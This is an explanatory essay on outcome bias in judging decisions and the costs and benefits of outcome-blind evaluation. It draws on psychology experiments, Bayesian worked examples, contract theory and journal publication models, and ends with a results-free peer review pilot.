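# What outcome-blind evaluation costs, and how revealing outcomes in stages can help

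## Why would anyone judge a decision without knowing how it turned out?

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision, a plan or a study without knowing how it turned out, so that luck doesn't affect the verdict. A journal does this when its referees assess a study before seeing the findings, and a company could do it by setting a manager's bonus before the sales figures come in. The case for it is that people who know a decision ended badly think worse of the decision itself, even when the result is no evidence of how well it was made. Psychologists have documented this since the 1980s. The case against it is that results often are evidence of how good a decision was, and that a judge who sees only plans may come to prefer familiar ones.

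### Three questions about one decision

Suppose a manager at an appliance company launches a new kettle nationwide. Her firm usually sells a new product in one region for six months first. She skips the trial because she has good reason to think a competitor is about to release something similar, and she puts the chance of a profitable launch at 70%. The kettle sells badly. When her directors review the year, they could be asking whether her decision was sound, whether she is competent, or whether the launch worked.

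Sales figures show whether the launch worked. Whether the decision was sound depends on what she knew, or could have found out, about the odds, the stakes and the alternatives when she made it. If 70% was a fair estimate of the chance of success and the firm could afford the loss, the launch may have been a sound decision despite the 30% chance of failure. Even if the kettle had sold well, she might still have been reckless to skip the trial. A judgement of this kind, about how good the reasoning, plan or method was given the information available beforehand, is a process verdict. The manager's competence is a separate question, about how well she is likely to choose next time. A single decision is weak evidence of that, since both able and poor managers make some good choices and some bad ones.

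A firm's shareholders depend on success, whoever decides on her promotion needs to know how competent she is, and whoever writes the rules for the next launch needs to know how sound the decision was. Problems arise when people let their answer to one of these questions affect their answer to another.

### Outcome bias

A judge shows outcome bias by rating the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, even though the result adds nothing relevant to the question asked. The standard demonstration is *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, in which Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments with students, mostly at the University of Pennsylvania.

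An outcome can be legitimate evidence when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by giving participants all the relevant facts that the decision maker had, including the probabilities. Stating the probabilities also helped separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once one knows that it happened.

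In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to evaluate the quality of the thinking. One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain who had given up work that he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. Participants rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Every participant saw both versions of each pair, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Even so, they rated the decision higher in the successful version in 44%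 of pairs and higher in the failed version in 9%.

The second experiment, with 41 participants and a wider scale from −30 to 30, tested whether a death on the operating table causes outcome bias by drawing attention to the risk of death, which would make the arguments against surgery seem more important. Participants therefore rated the importance of each argument as well as the decision. Outcome bias appeared throughout, at between 3.5 and 5 points. But the importance ratings shifted only where a physician had decided on surgery, not where the patient had decided or where the decision concerned a diagnostic test, so attention can explain at most part of the bias.

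Gambles leave much less doubt than medical cases about whether participants believed they had all the facts. In the third experiment, participants read about a man choosing between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, and the researchers told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble. When he gambled, participants rated him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such pairs, the average gap was 9.9 points, the largest on this scale in any of the experiments. When he took the certain $200, participants also rated him lower if they learned that the gamble would have paid.

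Participants might still have answered a different question from the one on the page, because in everyday speech a "bad decision" often just means one that ended badly. The fourth experiment therefore asked 29 people whether the outcome ought to count, and kept a rating only if the person who gave it had said no. It also specified that the physician who made the decision never performed the surgery, so participants had no reason to consider surgical skill. The gap fell to 2.9 points but did not disappear. The same people predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and there the gap was 3.4 points. The two biases correlated at 0.85 across participants, so people whose ratings of the decision depended more on the outcome also tended to let it affect their ratings of the physician more.

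Seeing both versions of a case might have hinted to participants that outcomes mattered, so in the fifth experiment each of 111 students saw only one. They imagined that a fellow student was choosing which of two decks to draw from on behalf of them both, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red and half black, and the other had an unknown mix. Some participants read that the student drew from the unknown deck, won, switched to the known deck and won again. Of these, 13 became more willing to let the student keep deciding for them and one became less willing. Among those who read the same story with two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had reasoned better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay.

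### How solid the finding is

The samples were small, and the first experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated its heart-surgery case with 692 people online, using preregistered hypotheses and analyses. Each person saw one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are larger than the original estimates for the same case (0.53 and 0.21), but the studies used different designs, so the comparison is unsafe. Participants also had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before rating anything, which may have drawn their attention to the outcome.

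Most of these participants said that one should take the outcome into account when evaluating a decision, and only 44 said that one should not. Baron and Hershey had excluded people who said one should from their fourth experiment. The main figures from 2023 therefore combine people who were swayed by outcomes against their own standard with people whose standard allows it. Among the 44, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the plausible range runs from about 0.2 to 1.1. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size among people who reject the influence of outcomes is much less certain.

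Neither study included a group that saw no outcome, so neither could tell whether good results inflate ratings or bad results depress them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, supply that comparison. They asked 191 Dutch physicians, most of them specialists in emergency medicine, to assess the care in four written cases, and varied at random whether each physician read of a good outcome, a bad one or none. In three of the cases the share who called the care adequate moved a good deal:

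| Case (quality of care, as set by the study's design) | Bad outcome | No outcome shown | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Learning the outcome changed physicians' judgments mainly when it didn't match the quality of the care. Compared with physicians who were told no outcome, those told of a bad one judged good care more harshly, and those told of a good one judged poor care more leniently. Hindsight bias probably contributed, because the physicians had no fixed probabilities to work from. In the abdominal case, those who read of a bad outcome put its likelihood at 32%, against 15% for those who read of no outcome.

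The bias also affects judgements of people. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors grade trainee doctors out of 10. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. Both versions of the case described the same oversight, and only the patient's recovery differed. Across six such cases, trainees averaged 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, with a pass mark of 6. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process, so someone reading their feedback would be unlikely to realise that the outcome had affected the grade.

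The effect does not always appear. In the fourth Dutch case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference to the ratings. The main preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* also did not reproduce an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical people judge a decision to be.

### Hiding the outcome, or delaying it

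The evidence suggests that the simplest remedy, telling judges to ignore the result, does not work. Seven of the last eight people in Baron and Hershey's first experiment said that outcomes should not count, and those seven showed the bias anyway. Letting judges choose whether to see the result does not seem to help either. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, found that people who could see exactly how much effort a worker had made still let luck affect their judgement of that effort, and did not avoid information about luck when they could. Handing the judgement to independent third parties also failed. If judges will not ignore the result or choose to avoid it, a procedure has to withhold it from them.

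One such procedure withholds the outcome altogether. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, a plan for an experiment, gives a plain example. One person, the agent, picks a lottery on behalf of another, the principal, who decides whether the agent deserves a bonus. Some principals decide on the agent's choice alone. Others decide after seeing what both lotteries paid. Loewenfeld models the second group's view of a choice as a weighted sum:

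perceived quality = λ × (value of the payoff obtained − value of the payoff forgone) + (1 − λ) × (value of the choice beforehand − value of the alternative beforehand)

The weight λ is the degree of outcome bias. It is 0 for a principal who looks only at the choice and 1 for one who looks only at the result, so making a principal decide on the choice alone forces it to 0. One of the planned lottery pairs shows why that could matter. Across three equally likely situations, the better lottery pays £19.98, £10.76 and £1.54, while the worse one pays £1.09, £19.53 and £10.31 in the same order. The better lottery's top, middle and bottom prizes are each 45p higher, but the worse lottery pays more in two of the three situations. A principal with λ = 1 would therefore reward an agent twice as often for picking the worse lottery as for picking the better one, giving an agent who wanted the bonus a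 reason to pick the worse one.

In the other procedure, staged unblinding, the judge records a blind verdict before seeing the outcome or other withheld information. The kettle company's directors could read the manager's pre-launch memo, with her market research and her 70%, and record whether they think her choice was sound. They would then see the sales figures and could add anything they learned from them. The first judgement would stay on file as a locked verdict, so anyone could see how much the result changed their view.

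Science also uses blind judging. In results-blind peer review, referees judge a study before seeing its findings. A registered report is an article whose plan a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the researchers collect or analyse the data.

### What blinding might cost

Suppose the directors adopt the strict version and never look at the sales figures. One objection is that they have thrown away evidence. They did not see how the manager formed her estimate, and the figures might have helped them tell whether she had read the market carefully or guessed.

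Another objection is that blinding favours conventional plans. If a manager knows that the directors will judge only her memo, she has a reason to propose the plan they expect from an able manager (at this firm, six months in a single region), even if her own information supports a different one. This is called conformism, and it could spread through a company without anyone intending it.

The remaining objection concerns the judges. Suppose the manager defies convention and launches nationwide, for good reasons that are hard to explain in a memo. Directors who judge the memo by the firm's habits may well mark the choice unsound. If the kettle then sells, they won't see the sales figures under this procedure, though those figures might have changed their minds. They will be just as likely to reject the next good idea that looks strange on paper.

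## How much evidence does a judge throw away by ignoring the outcome?

When directors ignore sales figures, they lose little evidence about whether a launch was sound if sound and unsound launches sell about equally often. The loss grows as those rates diverge, and it also depends on how much the directors could already tell from the manager's memo. We can use simple probability to calculate both effects and to work out when directors who give results too much weight would judge better without them.

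### When a result is evidence

Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, had officers in the Israel Defense Forces evaluate four versions of one military case. The decision maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation called for, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers judged the successful decisions more justified and better reasoned, and thought more highly of the man who made them.

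Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on judging decisions by their outcomes for failing to establish that such judgments are biased. The criticism matters because real judges, unlike the participants in the 1988 experiments, often know less than the decision maker did. The kettle manager may have heard about the rival product from a retailer who asked her to keep his name out of the memo. Her estimate would then rest on better evidence than the directors can see, and good sales would be a sign of that. Baron and Hershey noted that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. The manager has such a motive because the directors will judge her by the memo she wrote.

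Even a judge with all the same facts can misread what they support. Directors who have never launched an appliance might mistake an excellent market analysis for a mediocre one. Strong sales should make them less sure of that reading, because launches based on excellent analysis succeed more often. Neither problem arises in the roulette gambles from 1988, so they remain good evidence of bias. The Dutch emergency physicians could have misread the facts they were given, so some of the effect outcomes had on them may have been reasonable.

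Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that the criticism relies on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent (bad decisions fail, this decision failed, so this decision was bad). He also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. He is right that "bad decisions usually fail" does not by itself imply "this failed decision was probably bad". One also needs to know how often sound decisions fail and how likely this one was to be sound beforehand. With those figures, though, one can validly infer how likely it is that the decision was bad.

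### A thousand launches

Suppose the directors read the memo and think there is a 70% chance that the manager's decision was sound. (Her own 70% was a different figure, the chance that the launch would be profitable.) Suppose also that sound launches succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 40%. Out of 1,000 launches with memos like hers, the directors should expect:

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
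|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Unsound | 120 | 180 | 300 |

Of the 680 successes, 560 were sound, so good sales should raise the directors' confidence from 70% to 82%. Of the 320 failures, 140 were sound, so poor sales should lower it to 44%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if sound ÷ chance of the result if unsound)

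The odds that the decision was sound start at 7 to 3. Success doubles them, because it is twice as likely after a sound decision as after an unsound one, and failure divides them by three.

Now suppose the directors must call each decision sound or unsound. If they see only the memos, their best option is to call all 1,000 sound, which will be wrong for 300. If they also see the sales figures and call a decision sound only when it succeeded, they will wrongly call 120 decisions sound and 140 unsound. Seeing the outcomes therefore cuts the share of wrong verdicts from 30% to 26%.

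That is a modest gain, and it changes who suffers from the errors. The directors who see results catch 180 unsound decisions but also condemn 140 sound ones, which the blind directors never do. If wrongly condemning a decision does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly excusing one, directors would do better to ignore the failures.

The outcome provides almost no evidence if unsound launches succeed 75% of the time, as they might in a market where nearly everything sells. Success then raises the directors' confidence that the decision was sound only to 71%, and failure lowers it only to 65%. Since even a failed launch was probably sound, they should call every decision sound, and they will be wrong 30% of the time whether or not they see the sales figures.

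A longer record helps, but only slowly when sound and unsound decisions succeed at similar rates. Suppose one manager's decisions are all sound, but the directors know only that they are either all sound or all unsound. If sound decisions succeed 80% of the time and unsound ones 75%, the directors would need about 300 launches before a typical record raised their confidence that the decisions are sound from 70% to 95%. If unsound decisions succeed only 40% of the time, six or seven launches would be enough.

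### Holmstrom's informativeness principle

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives a general result about when an extra piece of evidence is worth using. It studies a principal who hires an agent but cannot see how hard the agent works. Because the payoff depends partly on effort and partly on luck, paying the agent by results gives him a reason to work but also exposes him to risk, which he dislikes. A flat wage would remove both the risk and the reason to work.

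In one of Holmstrom's examples, an agent repairs machines, and his effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed amount for one unit of it. When she sees only how long the machine ran, the best contract she can write gets half a unit of effort from him. If the machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't control, the owner can write a better contract when she can find out which part failed. For the same running time, she should pay him more if the fault was outside his control.

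The general result is known as the informativeness principle. An additional signal has value in an incentive contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing signals do not already contain. Write x for the existing signal, y for the new one and a for the action. The new signal is worthless when the joint probability of the two signals splits like this:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

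Only the second factor contains the action, and that factor does not contain y, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. If the probabilities do not split this way, some contract that uses y makes both parties better off, however noisy y is. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in research on this kind of problem.

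In Holmstrom's model, x is the payoff and y might be a supervisor's report. The kettle directors reverse these roles, with a process verdict as x and the sales figures as y. The same reasoning applies, at least if the firm is large enough not to worry about the risk of a single launch. The manager's bonus should then depend on the sales figures unless the process verdict already contains all the information they could provide about her decision. If the directors could observe the quality of her decision perfectly, using the figures would only add luck to her pay.

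This is consistent with the second version of the worked example, where the sales figures carried some information but made no difference, because a verdict of "sound" or "unsound" can't be adjusted slightly, as a bonus can. Holmstrom points out that an informative signal may be useless to a principal who has limited herself to simple contracts. He adds that his result doesn't show how valuable a signal is, so a signal might not be worth the cost of collecting it.

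Other assumptions matter more for the directors. In the basic model, both parties agree on the probabilities and both see the signal. Most importantly, the principal commits in advance to a payment for every possible result, and then pays it. She can therefore predict how hard a rational agent will work before she sees the result. When she docks the repairman's pay after an early breakdown, she is keeping to the terms that gave him a reason to work, not responding to a discovery that he was lazy. Holmstrom acknowledges that contracts inside firms rarely spell out such terms, and he relies on the firm's concern for its reputation to enforce the unwritten ones.

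The simplest reason an extra signal can do no harm in this setting is that whoever writes the contract can always ignore it (Duke University lecture notes, 2025). But the experiments on outcome bias suggest that directors cannot ignore sales figures once they have seen them.

### When a biased judge does better blind

Suppose the directors are so swayed by results that they call every failed launch unsound. The table compares them with directors who see no results and with directors who follow Bayes' rule. In every column, sound launches succeed 80% of the time.

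| Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | 70% sound; unsound launches succeed 40% of the time | 70% sound; unsound launches succeed 75% of the time | 90% sound; unsound launches succeed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Careful, sees the result | 260 | 300 | 100 |
| Condemns every failure | 260 | 365 | 220 |

In the first column the bias does no harm, because a careful judge would condemn the failures too. This fits Baron and Hershey, who thought that judging by results too readily would ordinarily be fairly harmless. In the second column the biased directors treat failure as if it were as revealing as in the first, and they would make fewer mistakes if nobody showed them the figures. When 70% of decisions are sound, condemning every failure leads to fewer mistakes than judging blind only when unsound launches succeed less than about 53% of the time.

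The third column has the same success rates as the first but a more informative memo, which leaves the directors 90% confident. If a launch from this group fails, there is still a 75% chance that it was sound. The biased directors condemn it anyway, and make more than twice as many mistakes as they would using the memo alone. So the better a judge can assess the reasoning directly, the less they gain from seeing the result and the more damage they can do by overreacting to it.

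Yes-or-no verdicts don't show smaller distortions in a judge's confidence, which would matter if the directors set a bonus in proportion to that confidence. One way to measure these distortions is the average squared error, which is the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a sound decision, 0 for an unsound one), squared and averaged over all the decisions. Lower scores are better. With 70% of decisions sound and success rates of 80% for sound decisions and 40% for unsound ones, a blind judge who always says 70% scores 0.210. A careful judge who sees the result scores 0.178. If a judge counts the one result as two independent results, her confidence rises to 90% after success and falls to 21% after failure. She scores 0.199, which is still better than the blind judge. If she counts it as three, her confidence moves to 95% or 8%, and she scores 0.229, which is worse than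 the blind judge.

When the result carries little information, a much smaller bias is enough to cancel the benefit of seeing it. With success rates of 80% and 75%, even a careful judge improves only from 0.2100 to 0.2093, and counting the result twice eliminates that gain.

American courts have to weigh the same considerations under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which says a judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Courts have traditionally worried that hearing about a bad outcome will prejudice jurors. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that bad outcomes can also be evidence of bad decisions, and sets out a framework for deciding how much weight they deserve and whether jurors should hear about them.

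### How much weight people give to luck

Whether to hide the result therefore depends on how strongly people overreact to it. Brownback and Kuhn tested this with 266 students playing for money. One player, the principal, wins $6 if a die lands on a winning number. She starts with one winning number, and a second player, the agent, can spend his own money to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She sees how many he bought and can then fine him up to $4, at a cost to herself of 25 cents per dollar of the fine. Since she already knows what he did, the roll of the die adds no evidence about it and should not affect the fine.

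Among principals who saw the roll before choosing the fine, a win reduced the fine by 67 cents, while each extra number the agent had bought reduced it by 36 cents. A win therefore reduced the fine by nearly as much as two extra numbers, which would have cost the agent a dollar.

Other principals chose the fine before they saw the roll, and their fines depended more on what the agent had done. Each extra number reduced their fines by 57 cents, a response 58% stronger than among the principals who saw the roll first. (The paper's introduction describes it as twice as strong.) This direct comparison between informed and blind judges favours the blind ones, but each group had only 33 principals. If hiding the roll had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, or 13% if the calculation accounts for whole sessions having played under the same rules.

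Among principals who could choose whether to see the roll first, 90% looked when it was free, and 30% would pay 25 cents to look. In this group each extra number reduced the fine by only 7 cents, so effort counted for even less than among principals who had no choice about seeing the roll. Agents seemed to understand the bias better than principals did. In another version, where agents decided whether the principal would see the roll, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses. Revealing a win reduced the fine by 34 to 44 cents.

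To test whether principals fine agents more after a loss only because they are annoyed at missing out on $6, Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no money at stake in the die roll and who also had to pay to fine an agent. These people fined agents 28 cents less when the principal won and 20 cents less for each extra number, so disappointment cannot be the whole explanation.

Another 100 people saw one round of an agent's play and guessed how many numbers he bought on average over all 13 rounds, with a $1 prize for a close guess. Their guesses were 0.16 higher if the roll had been lucky, for the same purchase, and 0.46 higher for each extra number he bought. Luck evidently did improve people's opinion of the agent, but it mattered far less in these guesses, relative to his purchases, than it did in the fines. Mistaken beliefs about the agent may therefore account for only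 part of the punishment.

Professionals also respond to results that carry almost no information. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, a study of professional basketball, found that coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was too narrow to show anything about how effective the team had been.

In the die game and in close basketball games, the right weight for the result was zero or close to it. Such cases establish that people overreact, but they cannot show how much people overreact to a result that deserves some weight. In the example above, a director who gives one launch the weight of two should still see the sales figures, but one who gives it the weight of three should not. We can't tell from these studies which is more typical. In *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) left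 to future work the related problem of how to get evaluators to use the relevant information in an outcome without misusing the rest.

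## What does a journal lose when it accepts studies without seeing the results?

A journal that accepts studies without seeing the results can't save its space for findings that would change what readers do. This loss is small when space is plentiful but grows as space becomes scarce. In exchange, the journal avoids printing the systematic overestimates that result when editors select striking findings. Blind review may also push researchers towards safe questions, whose answers will be of some use whatever they are. Editors who tried blind review expected this effect, but existing studies don't measure it well.

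The kettle directors wanted to judge a decision, and the sales figures mattered as evidence about it. A journal's readers want the result itself, such as whether a drug works or whether a tax cut raises employment. They care about the researchers' plan mainly because it affects how far they can trust that result. So even an editor with no outcome bias has a reason to look at the findings.

### Publishing what changes minds

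In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) worked out which results a journal should print if every publication uses up something scarce. In their model, the public chooses a policy, such as a tax rate, and the best choice depends on an unknown quantity, θ. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about θ. A researcher may then submit a study, consisting of an estimate of θ and a standard error (a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance). If the journal publishes the study, the public updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the policy that now looks best. Otherwise, the public keeps a default policy. Each publication uses up an amount c, which could represent readers' attention, since a paper in a leading journal draws attention away from others.

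In this model, a result that leaves the policy where it was isn't worth publishing, because the public would have made the same choice without it. The value of other results depends on the kind of policy. Suppose the harm from a wrong tax rate grows with the square of the error, an assumption called quadratic loss. The best policy is then the average of what the public believes about θ, and the benefit of publishing a study is the square of the distance by which it moves that average. Write X for the estimate, S for its standard error, and μ₀ and σ₀² for the mean and variance of the initial beliefs. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution, the journal should publish when

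|X − μ₀| ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²) × √c

Under this two-sided rule, the journal publishes estimates that are far enough above or below what people expected. The same rule is best if the public has no policy to choose and only wants to be as certain as possible about θ.

Suppose initial beliefs have mean 0 and variance 1, the study has a standard error of 1, and the publication cost is 0.25. The study is as precise as the initial beliefs, so the public moves its beliefs halfway to any published estimate. An estimate of 1 shifts the policy by 0.5, which produces a benefit of 0.25 and so equals the publication cost. The journal should therefore publish estimates above 1 or below −1 and reject the rest.

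A blind journal can't do this. If it publishes every such study, the public's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.5, and subtracting the publication cost of 0.25 leaves a net gain of 0.25 per study. A journal that looks at results publishes only 48% of the studies, so its average publication cost is 0.12 per submission. It still achieves 0.46 of the possible 0.50 improvement in policy, because the studies it rejects would have had little effect on policy. Its net gain is about 0.34 per submission. Blindness therefore reduces the net gain by 0.09 per submission, or roughly a quarter.

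That figure depends heavily on how scarce space is, as the same calculation shows for other publication costs:

| Cost of publishing a study | Estimates worth publishing | Share published | Net gain per submission if the journal sees results | Net gain if it publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | beyond ±0.2 | 89% | 0.491 | 0.490 |
| 0.25 | beyond ±1 | 48% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | beyond ±1.41 | 32% | 0.24 | 0 |

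An online archive with unlimited room resembles the top row and loses almost nothing by accepting studies without seeing their results. A leading journal is closer to the bottom row. Frankel and Kasy note that the top economics journals accept fewer than 6% of submissions.

A journal that can't see results can still choose between studies by their designs. Frankel and Kasy prove that its best rule is to accept every study whose standard error is below some limit. With a publication cost of 0.25, that limit is about 1.73, so the journal can do no better than to accept every study with a standard error of 1.

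Some policies are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run a job training programme. Suppose the government won't run it unless new evidence changes its mind. An estimate that the programme does harm would then have no effect on policy, however large the estimate was. The journal should use a one-sided rule and publish only when

X ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²) × c − (S²/σ₀²) × μ₀

where θ is now the net benefit of the programme. With the same numbers as before, the journal would publish estimates of at least 0.5. If people initially expected the programme to do harm, with μ₀ at −0.5, the bar would rise to 1.

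Both rules resemble tests of statistical significance, but they depend on how far the estimate moves beliefs, while significance depends on how many standard errors separate the estimate from a reference value. Suppose three studies each report an estimate four standard errors above zero, and initial beliefs again have mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 4 with a standard error of 1 moves the average belief to 2. An estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 moves it only to about 0.4, because the effect is small. An estimate of 40 with a standard error of 10 also moves it only to about 0.4, because the study is so noisy that readers should mostly disregard it.

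### What selection does to the numbers

A journal that selects large estimates will publish estimates that are too large on average. In the quadratic example, suppose the true value of θ is 0.5. Studies will produce estimates scattered around 0.5, but the journal publishes only those above 1 or below −1, and these average about 1.09, more than double the true value. Confidence intervals also become less reliable. If the true value is 0, only 84% of the published 95% confidence intervals will contain it.

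Frankel and Kasy prove that if the chance of publication depends on the estimate in any way, published estimates will be biased for at least some values of θ. Their result for confidence intervals is a little narrower, covering rules like the ones above, which reject everything inside some range and publish everything outside it. In their online appendix (2020), they construct other rules that select on the estimate and still leave confidence intervals with the right coverage, so selection does not always invalidate every standard method.

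The journal in the example can do more good by selecting studies by their results, despite the bias, because its readers are Bayesians. They know to give a study with a standard error of 1 only half the weight, so they would halve a published estimate of 2 whether or not the journal had selected it. When they see nothing published, they do need to treat that as weak evidence that somebody ran a study and found an effect near zero. Blind acceptance mainly benefits readers who take published numbers at face value, since they don't make these adjustments.

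The case for selection also depends on the journal's aim. If the aim is to print estimates that are as close as possible to the truth, and so are likely to hold up when someone repeats the study, the appendix shows that the journal should instead print unsurprising estimates and reject extreme ones. Blind acceptance falls between the two rules in both usefulness for policy and accuracy. It is less useful for policy than printing extreme estimates, but more accurate.

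### When a null result deserves space

A result that doesn't change the policy is worthless if nobody will run another study. Frankel and Kasy add a second period, in which new evidence arrives and the public chooses again. A null result published in the first period can then stop people from overreacting to the new evidence.

Suppose a precise study, with a standard error of 0.25, produces an estimate of exactly 0, which is what people expected. The journal rejects it. A noisier study, with a standard error of 1, later produces an estimate of 2, and the public, unaware of the first study, moves its average belief to 1. If the journal had published the null result, the average would have moved only to 0.11.

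The benefit depends on the precision of both studies. If the earlier and later policies matter equally, publishing that null result is worth about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a null result with a standard error of 1. Neither would justify a cost of 0.25, though the more precise one would justify a cost of 0.10. The benefit shrinks towards zero if the later study will be extremely precise, because that study alone will correct any mistake, or if it will be so noisy that it changes nobody's mind. The argument therefore supports publishing precise null results on topics where moderately precise studies are expected, but gives no reason to publish null results from small, noisy studies.

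### When a striking result is a warning

The model assumes that the journal knows how precise each study is. In practice, a study can have a coding error or a false assumption that its reported standard error doesn't reflect. An extreme finding can be evidence of such a problem, much as poor sales can be evidence of a poor decision.

The appendix describes the consequence, which can be large. For example, suppose nine studies in ten have a standard error of 1, while the tenth has a hidden flaw that raises it to 5. Initial beliefs again have mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 3 raises the chance that the study is flawed from 10% to about 20%, and moves the average belief to 1.2. An estimate of 6 raises the chance of a flaw to 99%, and moves the average belief only to 0.25. With a publication cost of 0.25, the journal should publish the first study and reject the second, even though the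 second estimate is larger.

A referee who never sees the findings can't make this check. But the check only helps if editors are suspicious of astonishing results, and many favor them instead. *Preregistration of exploratory research* argues that spectacular findings must often be irreproducible or false, and that some top journals nevertheless select for outstanding significance.

Frankel and Kasy's main analysis also leaves out researchers' incentives. Researchers who know that a journal rewards extreme estimates may try many analyses and submit the one with the largest effect, which makes a large published estimate less informative than in the model. The appendix considers a milder response, in which researchers report honestly but choose how precise a study to run. In that case, the journal still prefers extreme findings, but it does best to reject imprecise studies however striking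 their results, and to relax its standards somewhat for studies that are precise enough.

### A political science journal tries it

*Comparative Political Studies* tested results-free review in a special issue. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016), written by the issue's four guest editors, describes the test. Researchers could submit a plan for a study they had not yet carried out, or a completed study with every mention of the results removed. The editors and referees decided what to accept before seeing any findings.

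The journal received 19 submissions, nine of them plans for research not yet begun. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight submissions without review and sent the other ten to referees. They asked for revisions to three and eventually accepted all three. One was a laboratory experiment in the United Arab Emirates on whether images of authoritarian leaders increase support for the regime, and it found no evidence that they do. Another used the random assignment of audit cases in Brazil to show that auditors punish lawbreaking politicians more when institutions protect the auditors from political interference. The third was a survey experiment in Poland on how a protest movement's tactics affect the public's willingness to make concessions. Findley told Retraction Watch that one of the three studies had null results and a second had partly null results.

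The editors had worried that referees would write hasty reports, or that authors would list so many hypotheses that one was bound to succeed. Referees noticed such lists and rejected them. They paid more attention than usual to theory and to whether the design tested it. For every submission that involved fieldwork, someone asked whether the authors knew enough about the country. The editors thought the reports were better than the journal's average, though they were not neutral judges of their own project.

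None of the 19 submissions was a qualitative case study, a historical comparison or an ethnography. Most were experiments, and the rest were statistical analyses. This may be because of how the editors advertised the issue, or because of the journal's reputation for quantitative work. But Findley and colleagues also thought that some research can't be evaluated without its results. A historian who develops an explanation while reading an archive doesn't have a hypothesis separate from the findings, and an ethnographer may not know what the right questions are until the fieldwork is under way. Findley and colleagues feared that if journals insisted on results-free review, researchers would split into two groups with different standards and journals.

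### Would a null result matter?

Referees repeatedly asked whether a study would advance the debate if its hypotheses turned out to be wrong. They thought many of the rejected papers, and one of the accepted ones, would not. Some theories had seemed implausible from the start, so a failure to confirm them would surprise nobody. Other papers had not dealt with a simpler explanation, which a null result would only make look more plausible. Referees also complained that some experiments were so far removed from the theory that a null result would show only that the experiment was a poor test.

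Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, distinguish between checking whether a study's methods are sound and judging how much it will interest other researchers. They defend hiding the findings from referees who are judging methods, because a referee who dislikes a conclusion may find fault with the methods behind it. But the findings are relevant to judging interest, which depends partly on how novel the results are. The referees in the pilot had to judge interest without seeing the findings, by imagining each possible result and asking whether it would be worth reading.

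Outcome-blind evaluation puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage even if the referees have no prejudice against them. Suppose one unusual study in ten succeeds, and that a success is worth 3 to readers and a failure nothing. A routine study is worth 0.5 whatever it finds, and publishing any study uses resources worth 0.4. A journal that sees results can publish only the one success among ten unusual studies, for a net gain of 2.6. A blind journal would have to accept all ten to get that success, at a net loss of 1, so it should reject them all. Either journal would accept ten routine studies, for a net gain of 1.

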